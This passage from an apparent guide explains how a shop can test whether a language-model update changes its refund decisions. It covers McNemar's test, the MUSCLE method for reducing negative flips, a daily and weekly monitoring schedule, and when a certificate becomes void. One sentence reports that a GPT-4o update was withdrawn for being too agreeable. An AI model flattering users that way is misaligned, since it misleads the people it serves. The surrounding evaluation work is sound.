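McNemar's test shows whether the difference between the two counts could easily be chance. If an update makes the assistant neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b newly wrong decisions and c newly right ones, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the second update this is 20²/40, or 10. A neutral update would give a value at least this large only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the loss of accuracy is probably real. For the first update the value is zero, which is no evidence of a change in accuracy but doesn't show that nothing changed.

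Requests that didn't flip don't affect the formula's result. Adding thousands of easy requests that both versions get right would make the test longer and the percentages smaller without making the test more sensitive.

With very few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Suzuki did this for the two routes to Claude Haiku 4.5, where all four prompts with varying labels were on the same route. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), so the difference between the routes could easily be chance.

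Some decisions will flip even between two runs of the old version. Suppose chance adds 25 flips in each direction to the second update's results, making 55 newly wrong and 35 newly right. The formula now gives 20²/90, or 4.4, and p rises to about 0.035. The update is as harmful as before, but the evidence is weaker. To reduce this noise, the shop can run each request five times on each version and compare the majority decisions. It should also compare two sets of runs from the old version to learn how many flips to expect without an update.

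Then someone should read the newly wrong cases. If 25 of the 30 involve gift cards, the shop can switch to the new version for everything else and have staff decide gift card requests.

All this has to happen before the old version is shut down, because after that a team can compare the new version only with answers it has already saved.

### Training an update to make fewer new mistakes

Developers can also train a new version to keep giving the correct answers the old one gave. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues found that replacing a base model made some previously correct answers wrong, even when the fine-tuning stayed the same. They call these changes negative flips.

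Their method trains a small set of extra weights for the new model. Training keeps the new model close to its own predictions where it predicts the correct next token, and moves it towards the old model's predictions where it doesn't. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% when they updated from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A 40% reduction would cut 30 newly wrong refund decisions to 18.

Copying the old model everywhere could undo the new model's improvements, so it makes sense to copy it only in selected places. In an experiment described earlier, a Gemini model lost much of its accuracy after fine-tuning on answers from a far older model.

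The Llama models are old, so the 40% figure is not a forecast for current models. The method also requires access to the weights, and hosted services are offering less fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even OpenAI's active self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs, and their existing fine-tuned models will shut down when their base models do.

A shop that uses a hosted model can add a rule to its prompt for each group of newly wrong decisions, then test the prompt on fresh requests. If it runs a downloadable model instead, it never has to accept an update, though it has to use the same type of GPU and server settings to keep its answers steady.

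### A schedule for the refund desk

| When | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Every request | Saves the full context, retrieved documents, reply, model version, route, settings and fingerprint. Checks for unexpected characters and missing decisions |
| Every day | Reruns 50 fixed requests, including borderline ones, and compares the decisions with the usual ones |
| Every week | Has staff decide a random sample of live requests again. Reads the provider's change log and retirement page |
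| On a retirement notice | Saves several runs from the old version, counts the flips and prepares a new certification test |

The daily run matters because some changes last only a few days. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after four days because it made the model too agreeable, and it withdrew a version of o4-mini in less than a week.

The shop needs to decide in advance how many changed decisions will raise an alarm. If, on average, one of the 50 decisions differs from usual each day, an alarm set at five changes would go off by chance about once every ten months. A fault that changed another 16% of decisions would set off the alarm on about 96% of days. But a fault that changed another 0.8% would set it off on about one day in 80. To catch small faults like this, the shop also needs the weekly sample and a simple way for customers to report mistakes.

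The shop should keep its prompts and test requests in its own files, because OpenAI will close its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tools on 30 November 2026.

The next table shows how each change affects a certificate the shop already has.

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New model version, route, system prompt, returns policy, temperature or reasoning level | Void |
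| A correction by the provider that affects the shop's kind of input, such as photos | Void |
| New fingerprint, or a daily alarm with no known cause | Suspended until the shop has rerun the certified sample |
| New product or language | Still valid for the old requests, but doesn't cover the new ones |
| The model leaves ChatGPT, but the shop uses the API | None |

Rerunning the certified sample takes little work, because staff have already decided all 2,000 requests. If the results are much worse, the certificate is void. A prompt revised to fix the failures needs to be tested on a fresh sample.
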